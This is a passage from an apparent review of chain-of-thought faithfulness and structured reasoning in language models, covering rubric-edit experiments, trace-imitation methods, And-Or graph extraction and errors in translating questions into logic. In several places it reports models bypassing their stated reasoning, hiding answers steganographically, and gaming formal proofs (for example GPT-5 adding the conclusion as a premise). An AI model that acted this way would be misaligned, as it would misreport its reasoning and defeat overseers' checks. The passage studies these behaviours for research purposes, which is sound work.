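The RiceChem figures are the most encouraging. A grade can take up to nine values, so a model would rarely match the edited rubric by luck. AVeriTeC and TabFact have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would match about half the time. The 48% average on TabFact is therefore poor evidence that the models used the query at all.

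Larger models did better on RiceChem, where Qwen-3 1.7B followed 26% of the edits and Qwen-3 32B followed 86%. On CRUXEval the largest model, Qwen-3 235B, did worst. Its answers matched its own traces 74% of the time but the edited traces only 17% of the time. This is probably because a strong model can work out the result from the code, while a RiceChem grade is hard to reach without counting rubric items. Lanham and colleagues similarly found that ordinary chains of thought had less effect on the answers of models that could answer without them.

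The models generally followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. This is a drawback for the teacher, who would mostly want to correct mistakes. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the models received corrections only on problems where their own structure had been wrong, and these were probably harder.

### When a tool computes the answer

A model might fail to follow an edited rubric because it ignores the rubric or because it misapplies the rule *f*. To distinguish these causes, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applies *f*. The model still fills in the rubric, but then passes the list of true and false items to the tool, whose output is the answer.

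The drop is the share of answers that matched before the edit minus the share that matched both before and after it. In most cases the tool cut this drop to less than 3 percentage points. The exceptions included two small models on RiceChem, Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points), which often failed to copy the edited rubric into the tool call correctly. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two different figures for the drop without the tool. For Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC, it is 41 points in the main results and 63 in the tool experiment.

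The paper attributes much of the original failure to difficulty in applying the rule, but concludes that strong models on CRUXEval were bypassing the trace. The tool results alone can't show which explanation is right, because the tool both does the calculation and removes the model's chance to write a different answer. Bypassing is the better explanation for the strong models on CRUXEval, since a model that can predict the output of a whole function can surely double 7.

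Even with the tool, the rubric itself is only text and is not executed. The solver receives the list in the tool call, which the model may or may not have copied from the rubric. An engineer could remove this gap by having ordinary software read the rubric directly.

Following the structure more closely did not make the answers more accurate. Average accuracy with the tool was about the same on RiceChem (29% against 28%), but it fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. Some of the drop may come from badly formed calls. The tool will also turn a right answer into a wrong one if a model writes a wrong query but then answers correctly from the table. On AVeriTeC, the models scored 82% on average when they wrote no checklist.

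### Stronger instructions and training

Somov and colleagues also told the models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should trust it over everything else. This worked for some larger models on AVeriTeC. The share of problems where Qwen-3 32B matched both times rose from 50% to 76%. For Qwen-3 8B on CRUXEval, the share barely changed from 30%. Qwen-3 235B's accuracy on AVeriTeC fell from 40% to zero under the strongest instruction. That is so far below chance on a two-way question that the model was probably writing its verdicts in a form the scoring software could not read, so its other AVeriTeC results also deserve little weight.

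Training had a larger effect. Two models were trained to prefer responses that followed an edit over responses that stuck to the original answer. On RiceChem, the share of problems on which Qwen-3 8B's answer matched both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73%. On AVeriTeC, the same training raised its accuracy from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own checklists from 72% to 93%, but the share that also followed the edits went from 31% to 29%. The trained model's checklists and verdicts on AVeriTeC nearly always agreed, but a reader would have no more reason than before to think that the verdicts came from the checklists.

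### Which answers to count

The result of an intervention test also depends on which problems the researchers include. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, examined the practice of testing only problems that the model first answered correctly. Let *A* be 1 if the answer follows the edit and 0 if not, and let *C* be 1 if the original answer was correct and 0 if not. Testing only the correct ones changes the measured rate by

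Cov(*A*, *C*) / *P*(*C* = 1)

The covariance in the numerator is positive when the model follows edits more often on problems it got right than on those it got wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and follows the edit on 54 of those and on 20 of the other 40. It then follows the edit on 74% of all the problems but on 90% of those it got right. The formula gives the same difference, (0.54 − 0.74 × 0.60) / 0.60 = 0.16.

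Pan and Pan measured the difference on arithmetic problems where software could recompute the right answer after any edit. It was positive for all four models they tested, and was 7.4 percentage points for GLM-5.3 over 1,000 problems. Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 42.8% of that gap. They advise counting every problem whenever the right answer after the edit is known. *Breaking the Chain* mostly avoids this bias by testing wrong structures as well as right ones.

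### Restricting what each step can see

A designer can try to prevent a model from going directly from question to answer, rather than test whether it does. Creswell and Shanahan (2022) took this approach without a solver in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*. Their method, Selection-Inference, splits each reasoning step between two language models that receive different inputs.

One of their problems asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The context supplies three statements: a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, airports have runways, and more pathways usually mean less congestion. The system then works as follows:

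1. The selection model reads the question and the context, and outputs only the labels of the statements it chooses, such as "sent 3". Software replaces the labels with the statements.
2. The inference model reads those statements but not the question, and writes something that follows from them. Here it writes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
3. Software adds this conclusion to the context, and the two models repeat the process. The next conclusion is that more runways at an airport usually mean less congestion.
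4. After each round, a further model, the halter, judges whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If so, it picks the option that most closely matches, "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

With *s* for the selected statements, *i* for the conclusion and *N* for the inference model, the second step is

*i* ~ *N*( · | *s* )

The question is missing from this line, as it was from the line for a solver. Unlike a solver, *N* is a neural network and can make mistakes.

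Creswell and Shanahan call a trace connected if every selected statement comes from the context or from an earlier conclusion. The labels guarantee this because the selection model cannot write its own statements. A trace is valid if it is connected and every conclusion follows from the statements selected for it. Validity depends on the inference model reasoning correctly, so the design does not guarantee it, but a reader can check each conclusion against the few statements selected for it.

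The restrictions would help with the stray note in the triangle problem. If the note were part of the context, it could enter the argument only if the selection model chose it, and the reader would then see it in the trace. But the selection model is still given the question, so it could choose statements that favour an answer it is already biased towards. The halter is given the answer options, so it might choose a plausible one that the conclusion does not support. Training does little to encourage either behaviour, since Creswell and Shanahan trained each model separately and never rewarded the whole system for right answers.

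The system correctly answered 88.1% of questions on ProofWriter and 78.1% on a set of school science questions, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. It can also answer "unknown" if the halter never stops the reasoning. The method needs a context that contains the necessary facts, which both datasets provide.

### Imitating a program's trace

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, gave a single model more freedom and then measured how it used it. In their method, Program Trace Prompting, the model sees descriptions of a program's functions and records of what they returned on a few examples, but no code. It then writes the record for a new input. Often no such program could exist in ordinary Python. For a question about whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the model might write that

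- `sport_for('Santi Cazorla')` returned `'soccer'`
- `sport_for('scored a touchdown.')` returned `'NFL football and rugby'`
- `consistent_sports('soccer', 'NFL football and rugby')` returned `False`

The model supplies each result from what it has learned, and no software looks up the footballer. The method scored 86.4% on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard with one of Anthropic's Claude models, compared with 85.5% for chain of thought, and 99.3% of the function calls were well formed.

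This format lets a reader locate an error. If `sport_for` returns `'rugby'` for Cazorla, that step is wrong. If it returns `'soccer'` but the next line compares `'rugby'` with the touchdown, each step is right for its inputs and the model has copied the wrong value between them. Cohen and Cohen found errors of this second type, which they call non-local, in 2.6% of all traces and in 22% of the traces with wrong answers.

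The format does not guarantee that a step uses only the inputs it lists. Cohen and Cohen showed this by removing the first input from `consistent_sports`, a step that compares two sports, so that it received only one. Accuracy would have collapsed if the step had used only that input, but it was 98.4%, compared with 97.4% for the intact version. The model could still see the missing sport earlier in the trace.

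They then ran the broken step in isolation, with only its listed input, and put the result back into the trace. The new result agreed with the original only 56.8% of the time. Final accuracy was still 97.4%, because the model often added another `consistent_sports` call later in the trace and got the right result there. The final answers alone would not have revealed the problem, but the increase in average trace length from 4.30 steps to 4.65 was a sign of it.

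Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on its listed inputs. They ran similar checks on 25 steps from 12 language tasks. The traces changed significantly in only three cases, and one of those changes may have had another cause. Most steps may therefore be modular, though finding no difference does not prove it.

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, later trained models to write traces like these. They check the traces automatically, using hand-written rules for known bad patterns and statistical models that flag unusual traces. These audits can identify traces that probably contain errors, but a typical trace could still have had no influence on the answer.

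### Simulating a search

In *FLARE*, Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024) had models write logic programs and then imitate running them. The model first writes a plan, then a program in Prolog, a logic programming language that searches by backward chaining. It then writes out the search Prolog would perform, and finally the answer. This is meant to handle questions such as whether all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good, where a strict program might lack a fact that the model can supply during the imitated search.

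This flexibility seems to help on such questions. On StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 scored 65.5% with FLARE, 51.7% with chain of thought and 51.5% with Faithful CoT. A model is a poor substitute for a solver in calculations, as Codex's results without an interpreter showed. On their algorithmic tasks, Tong and colleagues compared running programs with having a model simulate the same programs. In 33.1% of cases, only running the program gave the right answer. In another 1.6%, only the simulation did, so the model cannot have reached those answers by carrying out the program exactly.

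FLARE's main contribution to explanation is a way to measure such departures. When the program is valid, Arakelyan and colleagues run it in Prolog and compare the real search with the simulated one using ROUGE-Lsum, which measures how much text the two share, line by line. They also look for parts of the program that the simulated search never used and for facts that appear in that search but not in the program. They treat these facts as hallucinations unless the model derived them during the search. Correct answers had more overlap between program and search than incorrect ones (37.9% of relations against 29.3%) and fewer unused relations (4.1% against 7.7%).

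The score is a seriously limited measure of faithfulness. A simulated search could differ from the real one only in its last line, with "fails" instead of "succeeds", and still score highly. The model also has the question, plan, program and search in its input when it writes its final answer, so even a perfect simulation need not determine that answer. The score covers only the programs that run, on average 67% of them. Running those programs gave the right answer in only 47% of cases, so a model that followed them exactly would often have been wrong.

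### Explanations that another system can carry out

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests explanations by having a separate system follow them. The model writes its reasoning as a list of operations, without intermediate results or the final answer. A "blind" verifier receives the list but not the question, and tries to reach the answer. Within the verifier, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) interprets the steps, and conventional software does operations such as arithmetic. For the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, the list might say to square 5 and 12, add the squares, take the square root, and add the result to 5 and 12. The verifier would get 30.

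Yang tested four ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini on 200 problems from each of six datasets. The table shows the share of correctly answered problems for which the verifier also reached the correct answer.

| Dataset | Type of question | Verifier also correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school maths | 98.1 |
| MATH | competition maths | 95.4 |
| CRUXEval | predicting what code returns | 94.9 |
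| MMLU | knowledge from many subjects | 85.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | mixed reasoning | 68.2 |
| HotpotQA | facts from several documents | 38.5 |

A success shows that the steps are sufficient to reach the answer, but not that the model used them. This is still useful, since a vague or incomplete explanation would fail. But the system that remembered the 13 from a 5-12-13 triangle and then printed a valid derivation would pass, because the verifier doesn't examine how the first model got its answer.

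The test also penalises some faithful explanations. Yang calls an explanation trustworthy if the verifier recovers the correct answer from it, so a system that added the legs to get the wrong answer, 17, and accurately reported doing so would fail. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers in this way. For HotpotQA, Yang attributes the low figure to facts missing from the steps, which is a different defect from unfaithfulness.

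### Whether the model respects the structure

In 2024, Anwar and colleagues anticipated the main difficulty with these designs, which is that imposing a structure does not guarantee that the model respects its intended meaning. They raised this objection while noting reports that breaking a problem into separate parts improves faithfulness. They cite steganography, the hiding of information in an innocent-looking message. For instance, a model could use the order of a checklist's items to record an answer that the items do not support.

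The broken `consistent_sports` step supports the objection even though it involves no hidden code. The isolated run showed that the step's listed inputs were not an accurate record of where its output came from. Yet Cohen and Cohen could run that experiment only because the step had listed inputs. Similarly, Somov and colleagues could count the answers that departed from a rubric because the rubric implied one grade. The best reply to Anwar and colleagues is that structure does not make a model faithful, but it turns some kinds of unfaithfulness into errors that software can count.

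How much a test helps depends on whether it checks for the right behaviour, and a model can shift to behaviour the test doesn't cover. When Amonkar and colleagues warned models not to solve scheduling problems before writing the program, some programs stopped printing a ready-made itinerary but fixed the order of the visits in advance. A check for printed answers would have recorded an improvement, although the model had still made part of the decision before the solver ran.

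## Rules and And-Or graphs fitted to a trained network

Researchers can also derive a set of rules, a program or an And-Or graph from a trained network to describe what it does. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) call this approach extraction in *Symbols and Neurons*, their review of 273 studies that combine deep networks with symbolic explanations. By their definition, extraction leaves the network unchanged and returns a readable structure whose predictions approximate the network's.

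In the systems the review calls hybrid, symbolic reasoning is one of the steps that produce the prediction. Faithful CoT and Logic-LM fit that description. The review counts 79 studies of extraction, 123 of hybrids, and 71 of methods that use rules to guide a network's training. The number of extraction studies has levelled off, with 37 in 2020–2022 and 35 from 2023 to June 2025, while the number of hybrid studies rose from 46 to 69.

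An extracted structure plays no part in producing the network's answers, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to be faithful. But Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims to guarantee mathematically that the And-Or graphs it derives from trained networks are faithful.

### Hiding inputs and recording outputs

The method comes from Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. They hide parts of an input by replacing them with a neutral "baseline" value, such as the average over many examples, and record the network's output for every combination of hidden and visible parts.

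Suppose a network scores how strongly a text seems to be about food, and the text is "hot dog". Write *v*(*T*) for the output when only the words in the set *T* are visible. The four outputs might be:

| Visible words | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "hot" | 1 |
| "dog" | 1 |
| both | 5 |

The interaction of a set of inputs *S* is the part of the output that appears only when all of *S* is visible. With |*S*| for the number of inputs in *S*,

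*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*), summed over every set *T* within *S*, including the empty set and *S* itself.

For "hot dog" this gives

- *I*(neither) = 0
- *I*(hot) = 1 − 0 = 1
- *I*(dog) = 1 − 0 = 1
- *I*(hot, dog) = 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3

The interactions add back up to 5. The output for a partly hidden text is the sum of the interactions whose words are all visible. With "dog" hidden, that is 0 + 1 = 1.

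Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. A better-known measure, the Shapley value, divides each interaction equally among its members, so "hot" and "dog" would each receive 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. The interactions are more informative because they show that 3 of the 5 points depend on the words appearing together.

The method requires 2ⁿ runs of the network for *n* inputs, so thirty inputs would take over a billion runs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it is far from efficient. They plot results for 8 to 12 inputs, or 256 to 4,096 runs. They cut each handwritten digit into eight parts by hand to get so few inputs from an image.

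### From interactions to an And-Or graph

Ten inputs produce 1,024 interactions, too many to read, but Ren and colleagues found that most were close to zero. They removed interactions one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least worsened the fit to the network's outputs. For most of their networks, 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate the output.

They measure how much of the output the remaining interactions explain with a ratio *R*. Let *A* be the sum of the sizes of the remaining interactions, ignoring minus signs, and let Δ be the difference between the network's output on the full input and the total of those interactions. Then

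*R* = *A* / (*A* + |Δ|)

Removing *I*(dog) from the example would lower the interactions' total from 5 to 4, so *R* would be 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. Ren and colleagues' curves show that a few interactions explain most of the output. But *R* depends only on the full input, where errors can cancel. If pruning removed interactions of +2 and −2, *R* would be 100%, but the graph would be wrong by 2 whenever hiding a word switched off only one of them.

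A later note from the same group, *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023), describes a stricter approach that limits the error on every masked input, for example to 5% of the difference between the outputs with the whole input visible and the whole input hidden.

The remaining interactions then become an And-Or graph. Each interaction is an And node, with its inputs below it. If several interactions share a group of inputs, that group can have its own node. For example, "it" and "easy" might occur together in several interactions in "sit down and take it easy". The interaction of "take", "it" and "easy" would then consist of "take" and the shared node. The software adds a shared node only if doing so shortens the description of the whole graph.

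Ren and colleagues call the root an Or node, but it adds up the effects of all the And nodes whose inputs are visible, and some of those effects are negative. The Or nodes in the parcel example needed only one successful alternative.

The graphs can reveal a network's mistakes. For one network that judged whether sentences were acceptable English, the graph showed that the fragment "she was" lowered the score of a whole sentence, even though the fragment is good English. The two networks for this task were right only about 65% of the time.

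### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues describe the graph's faithfulness as "theoretically guaranteed". By this they mean that the interactions reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the input. Before pruning, they always do, as the example shows when written out in full:

*v*(neither) + [*v*(hot) − *v*(neither)] + [*v*(dog) − *v*(neither)] + [*v*(both) − *v*(hot) − *v*(dog) + *v*(neither)] = *v*(both)

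Everything on the left cancels except *v*(both), whatever the four numbers are. If the outputs were 7, −2, 40 and 3, the interactions would be 7, −9, 33 and −28, which add up to 3. The same cancellation works for any number of inputs and for any function, including a table of random numbers. The theorem is correct, but we can't learn anything specific about neural networks from it. It rewrites 2ⁿ outputs as 2ⁿ interactions without adding or losing information.

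This also explains the tiny errors that Ren and colleagues report. On three tabular datasets, their method's average squared error was below 0.00000001, while other methods' errors ranged from about 35 to hundreds of millions. They calculated their method's error with all the interactions included, so the remaining error is rounding. It does not measure the accuracy of the pruned graph that a person would read.

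They also tested the method on functions whose structure they knew. For functions such as *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₃*x*₄*x*₅ + *x*₄*x*₆, where every *x* is 0 or 1, it found exactly the right groups of inputs. For networks trained to imitate And-Or functions, the overlap with the right groups was 0.97 or 0.98 out of 1, against 0.35 to 0.90 for rival measures. These are good results for finding which inputs matter together, but they don't show how the networks combined those inputs, because the method doesn't use a network's internals.

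The theorem also says that no other set of And interactions would reproduce the outputs. But the relations need not be And relations. Li and Zhang show that Or interactions, which take effect when at least one of their inputs is visible, can reproduce any outputs just as exactly. Here are both versions for "hot dog":

| Type of interaction | "hot" | "dog" | "hot" and "dog" as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
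| And | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Or | 4 | 4 | −3 |

With only "hot" visible, the Or version gives 4 − 3 = 1, because one visible word is enough to trigger the pair. With both visible, it gives 4 + 4 − 3 = 5. The words reinforce each other in the And version but partly duplicate each other in the Or version.

Li and Zhang choose the mixture of And and Or interactions whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Here the sum is 5 for the And version and 11 for the Or version, so their rule favours the And version. The rule is sensible for keeping explanations short, but a shorter explanation isn't necessarily closer to how the network works.

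### The same outputs from different processes

Three different programs could produce the "hot dog" outputs:

- one looks up the answer in a table with four rows
- one adds 1 for each visible word, and 3 more if both are visible
- one counts the visible words, *k*, and calculates (3*k*² − *k*) / 2

All three programs get the same And-Or graph, but only the program that adds 3 for the pair works the way the graph shows. The program with the formula never checks for the pair. So the graph can match the outputs exactly without being faithful to the process that produced them.

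Researchers would have to intervene inside a network, much as Somov and colleagues edited rubrics, to find out whether it computes its score the way the graph suggests. They might look for a part of the network that responds to "hot dog", disable it, and check whether the interaction of 3 disappears while the two separate effects remain.

Each graph also covers only one input and its masked versions. The graph for "hot dog" does not show how the network would score "hot day", which needs a graph of its own.

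### The case for matching outputs

Ren and colleagues say they are studying the mathematical relationship between a network's inputs and outputs, which is a reasonable reply. Hiding an input is a real intervention on the network, and the full set of interactions predicts the result of every such intervention. Many other explanation methods rank inputs by importance without predicting these results. Someone who wants to know whether a loan application would have scored differently without a particular entry is asking about the network's outputs and may not care about its internal steps.

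The strongest evidence for the method is that 10 to 100 interactions are usually enough to match a trained network's outputs. The algebra does not guarantee this, so it is a finding about how trained networks behave. If the 1,024 outputs for ten inputs were random numbers, nearly all the interactions would matter, and pruning to 50 would ruin the match.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes three conditions under which a proof shows that And interactions must be sparse, meaning that few of them matter:

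- the network has no interactions among very large numbers of inputs
- its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible
- its confidence stays fairly stable when parts of the input are hidden

The paper argues that well-trained networks commonly meet these conditions, partly because interactions among very many inputs tend to be over-fitted patterns. This helps explain the sparsity, but all three conditions concern the network's outputs on masked inputs, so they don't show how the network computes those outputs either.

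The same applies to the mathematical properties that *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples* (2025) cites as reasons to rely on And interactions. For example, if a function outputs 3 when both words are visible and 0 otherwise, the formula assigns 3 to the pair and 0 to everything else. These properties make the formula a principled way to divide a score, but it would divide the look-up table's score in the same way.

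The number of interactions also depends partly on the baseline values used to hide inputs. Ren and colleagues adjusted these values to make the interactions sparser, but kept each within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average. They call choosing the best baseline an open problem. An input with parts hidden may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the network may not respond to it as it does to ordinary inputs.

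The interactions seem to capture something specific to each network that a description of the task alone would not. Ren and colleagues trained pairs of five-layer networks on the same census data, starting from different random parameters. The similarity between their interactions was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.47 when the networks were also trained on deliberately altered inputs.

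### Replacing the network with a program

Extraction gives a much stronger guarantee if the extracted structure then replaces the network. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, present a system called INTERPRETER that does this for programs that play games and control simulated robots. It works as follows:

1. A trained network plays the game, and the software records each situation and the action that the network chose.
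2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these examples. The tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests.
3. The tree plays the game, and the network supplies the action it would have chosen in each situation. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new tree.
4. After ten trees, the software turns the one that plays best into a Python program made of if-else statements.

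Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes can lead to situations that the network would never reach. The tests can also compare two quantities, such as a player's current and previous positions. Without such comparisons, no tree came close to the network's performance on the Atari games.

Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, and programs with as few as 16 nodes beat them on three. The 64-node programs also matched the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. A program that consistently plays better than a network must sometimes choose different actions, so it cannot be an accurate description of that network. It doesn't have to be one if it replaces the network, because the program then chooses the actions.

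Kohler and colleagues demonstrated the advantage by editing the programs. In Pong, the opponent's paddle nearly always moves with the ball, and one of the program's six tests used the paddle's vertical position. That test would go wrong if the opponent stopped moving after returning the ball. They replaced the paddle's position with the ball's, which prevented the drop in performance against a motionless opponent and did not affect ordinary play.

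Seaquest's reward did not encourage players to bring rescued divers to the surface. With one added line that made the program go up when it had a diver on board, the share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. By contrast, changing a node in one of Ren and colleagues' graphs would not affect the network.

In another experiment, Kohler and colleagues extracted a program from a human expert's rule for fertilising maize. The expert's rule was to apply amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program chose exactly the same actions but used different tests, such as whether a nitrogen measurement minus the number of days since planting was below −39.5.

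Kohler and colleagues present the program as an interpretation of the expert's rule, and an agricultural specialist confirmed that the features it uses made sense. The program is a plausible explanation and matches every output, but the expert only counted days. If the program made the fertilising decisions itself, it would be a faithful explanation of them.

### Keeping the network or replacing it

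Ren and colleagues' graph is an example of what Stan and colleagues call extraction. INTERPRETER also starts as extraction, but it no longer fits the definition once the program replaces the network in making decisions. The whole system would be a hybrid if a neural network first had to find the ball and paddles in the picture. Kohler and colleagues instead read a list of objects and their positions from the game's memory, so their results don't cover object recognition. The program also can't use anything missing from that list, such as the oxygen level in Seaquest if the list leaves it out.

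A replacement must also be small enough to read. In a study by Kohler and colleagues, 19 machine learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER highest among four kinds of Pong player for explainability, interpretability and trust. These ratings are weak evidence that people would notice a fault. Stan and colleagues cite experiments with 3,800 participants in which people who saw a transparent model were worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

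Stan and colleagues recommend extraction when an organisation needs to explain a network that it already uses and cannot change. They advise checking regularly that the extracted structure still matches the network, because the match can deteriorate as the data change. When the explanation must be a record of the decision itself, they recommend a hybrid. Replacing the network would lose much of its performance on a task like controlling Walker2d, where even a program with 64 nodes fails.

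## Translating a question into a formal language

The third premise in the case for structured representations is that the representation expresses the user's question. A solver cannot test this premise because it never receives the question.

### Errors of syntax and errors of meaning

A translation has a syntax error if it breaks the grammar of the formal language, for example by leaving out a bracket. The solver stops and reports the error, and the translator can try again. A translation has an error of meaning if it is grammatical but expresses something different from the text. The solver usually runs such a translation without reporting an error.

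In *Logic-of-Thought*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models translate the rules and starting positions of puzzles into answer set programming. With GPT-4o as the translator, the system solved all 600 grid puzzles, including 200 Sudokus, and scored at least 97.5% on four tasks about stacking blocks. The other models they tried made more mistakes. In every failure the researchers examined, the solver had worked correctly but the model had mistranslated the starting position.

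In one Sudoku, the last row was `000000059`, where 0 stands for an empty cell. The translation was grammatical but described a different puzzle, because it put the 5 and the 9 in the seventh and eighth columns, one column too far left.

Another question was whether someone could move an aquamarine block from a teal block to a silver one. The move was impossible because the aquamarine block was on the table. The translation changed the move to start from the table, which made it possible. People often correct a slip of the tongue in the same way, but this question tested whether the move was possible as stated.

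Li and colleagues think people can easily find and fix such mistakes. That is true of a Sudoku, where a reader can compare the 81 cells one by one, but less true of a contract.

### One sentence, two formulas

Sometimes the text itself has more than one meaning. "Every reviewer read a paper" can mean that each reviewer read some paper, not necessarily the same one, or that there is one paper that they all read. In first-order logic, these are

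- ∀x (Reviewer(x) → ∃y (Paper(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))
- ∃y (Paper(y) ∧ ∀x (Reviewer(x) → Read(x, y)))

where ∀x means "for every x", ∃y means "there is a y", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". Suppose the only reviewers are Dana, who read only paper 1, and Eli, who read only paper 2. The formula that starts with ∀x is true, and the one that starts with ∃y is false.

Suppose the sentence is a premise, and the user asks whether there is a paper that every reviewer has read. A prover answers "true" if it receives the ∃y formula and "uncertain" if it receives the ∀x formula, which leaves open whether the reviewers read the same paper. Each answer is correct for its formula, but a user who sees only the answer won't know that the translator chose between two readings of the sentence.

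Another premise can help show which meaning the writer intended. If the text adds that Dana and Eli have read no paper in common, this contradicts the ∃y formula, and a solver that checks the premises for contradictions will detect it. Without such a premise, a reader can't tell from the formulas which meaning was intended.

Sentences often have more than one legitimate reading. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites an audit of existing translations in which this was true of up to 48% of the sentences. It is therefore a mistake to mark a translation wrong just because it differs from a single reference formula.

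The reference formulas may also be wrong. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 42.5% of the formulas in FOLIO, a dataset written by experts, were incorrect. Correcting the labels changed the models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points, so the FOLIO scores of systems such as Logic-LM are less certain than they look.

### Facts that the question does not contain

In the Faithful CoT program about whether an apple sinks in water, the language model supplied both densities and the rule that a thing sinks if it is denser than water. The question mentions none of these, so everything a sceptical reader might dispute came from the model's translation.

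The rule needs checking as much as the numbers do. A steel ship floats because its hull encloses a lot of air. But steel is nearly eight times as dense as water, so a program that applied the rule to the steel alone would wrongly conclude that the ship sinks, even though its densities and its comparison were correct.

A reader cannot check these additions against the question, because nothing in the question corresponds to them. Under the third premise, such a program therefore has to express what the question states and add only what is true and relevant.

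### Premises chosen to fit an answer

A biased translator can also exploit the freedom to choose premises. Suppose a model has already settled on an answer *a*, perhaps because of a hint in its input. Many representations *r* satisfy *S*(*r*) = *a*, and the model only has to write one of them. To get "yes" for the apple, it could overstate the apple's density, write a rule under which all fruit sinks, or list "the apple sinks" as a premise. In each case, the solver would derive "yes" by valid steps.

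Amonkar and colleagues found something close to this in scheduling problems, where 9% of the working programs took some or all of the answer from the model's chain of thought. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for it in logic. They gave 303 problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and asked for formulas and a proof in Lean. They counted a translation as "gaming" if its errors allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not have. This definition depends only on the result, not on what the model intended.

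In the main experiment, the model wrote the formulas and the proof together. The researchers sometimes let it choose the answer and sometimes told it which answer to prove. When they assigned the answer, they ran each problem twice, once for "true" and once for "false", and the model could report failure. A model that distorted the premises to fit the assigned answer would have proved both. After the researchers set aside eight faulty FOLIO problems, the model proved both answers on at most four of the rest in any condition. On the other dataset it did so on 3 to 11 of the 100 problems, partly because some questions were ambiguous.

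The models usually reported failure rather than force a proof. Of 124 wrong "true" or "false" answers, 95 used formulas that a language model acting as judge rated as faithful. Pressure from the prompt seemed to make unfaithful formulas somewhat more common among the wrong answers. When the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, 17 of 49 wrong answers had unfaithful formulas, compared with 12 of 75 without the hint.

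The results changed when the researchers split the work into two calls. The model wrote the formulas in the first call, and the second received them with an instruction to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added a premise of its own in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions the researchers analysed, 59 were the conclusion itself. GPT-5 mostly did this after an earlier attempt at the proof had failed, and software could detect it by comparing the formulas from the two stages.

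DeepSeek-R1 added a premise only once, but it sometimes made the proof easy at the first stage. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula, having written in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The answer, "true", was correct, and the judge found no fault.

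Most people would make the same inference, since the medals won in Tokyo were obviously won at the Games there, but the formulas don't show that an inference was made. A faithful translation would have kept the two statements separate and added a rule connecting a host city with its Games, so that a reader could accept or reject the rule.

Models therefore do sometimes choose premises to fit an answer, but this experiment does not suggest that they do so routinely when they are free to answer "uncertain". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some cases, because the judge they relied on overlooked clear errors. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge did not flag the error.

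### How errors add up

Even an unbiased translator has to get every relevant sentence right. If it translates each sentence correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then

probability that a text of *n* sentences is wholly right = *p*ⁿ

A translator that is 98% accurate per sentence gets a 20-sentence text entirely right about 67% of the time, and a 100-sentence text about 13% of the time. To get 95% of 20-sentence texts entirely right, it would need to be about 99.7% accurate per sentence.

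Real errors tend to cluster in difficult texts, which leaves more of the other texts without errors. If 20-sentence texts contain an average of 0.4 errors each, between 60% and 98% of the texts must be entirely correct, however the errors are distributed. An error also doesn't affect the answer if the answer doesn't depend on the sentence containing it.

Per-sentence accuracy does not count errors that arise only between sentences. Suppose a text contains the sentences "Every student has a library card" and "Maria is a pupil at the school." The formulas `Student(x) → HasCard(x)` and `Pupil(maria)` are each reasonable translations, but a solver treats `Student` and `Pupil` as unrelated, so it cannot conclude that Maria has a card.

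*Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this symbol drift. Most logic datasets repeat the same words for the same idea, so it rarely appears when models are tested on them. The researchers rewrote five datasets with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures while trying to keep the logic the same. The middle columns of this table show how often GPT-4's formulas led to the right answer before and after the rewriting.

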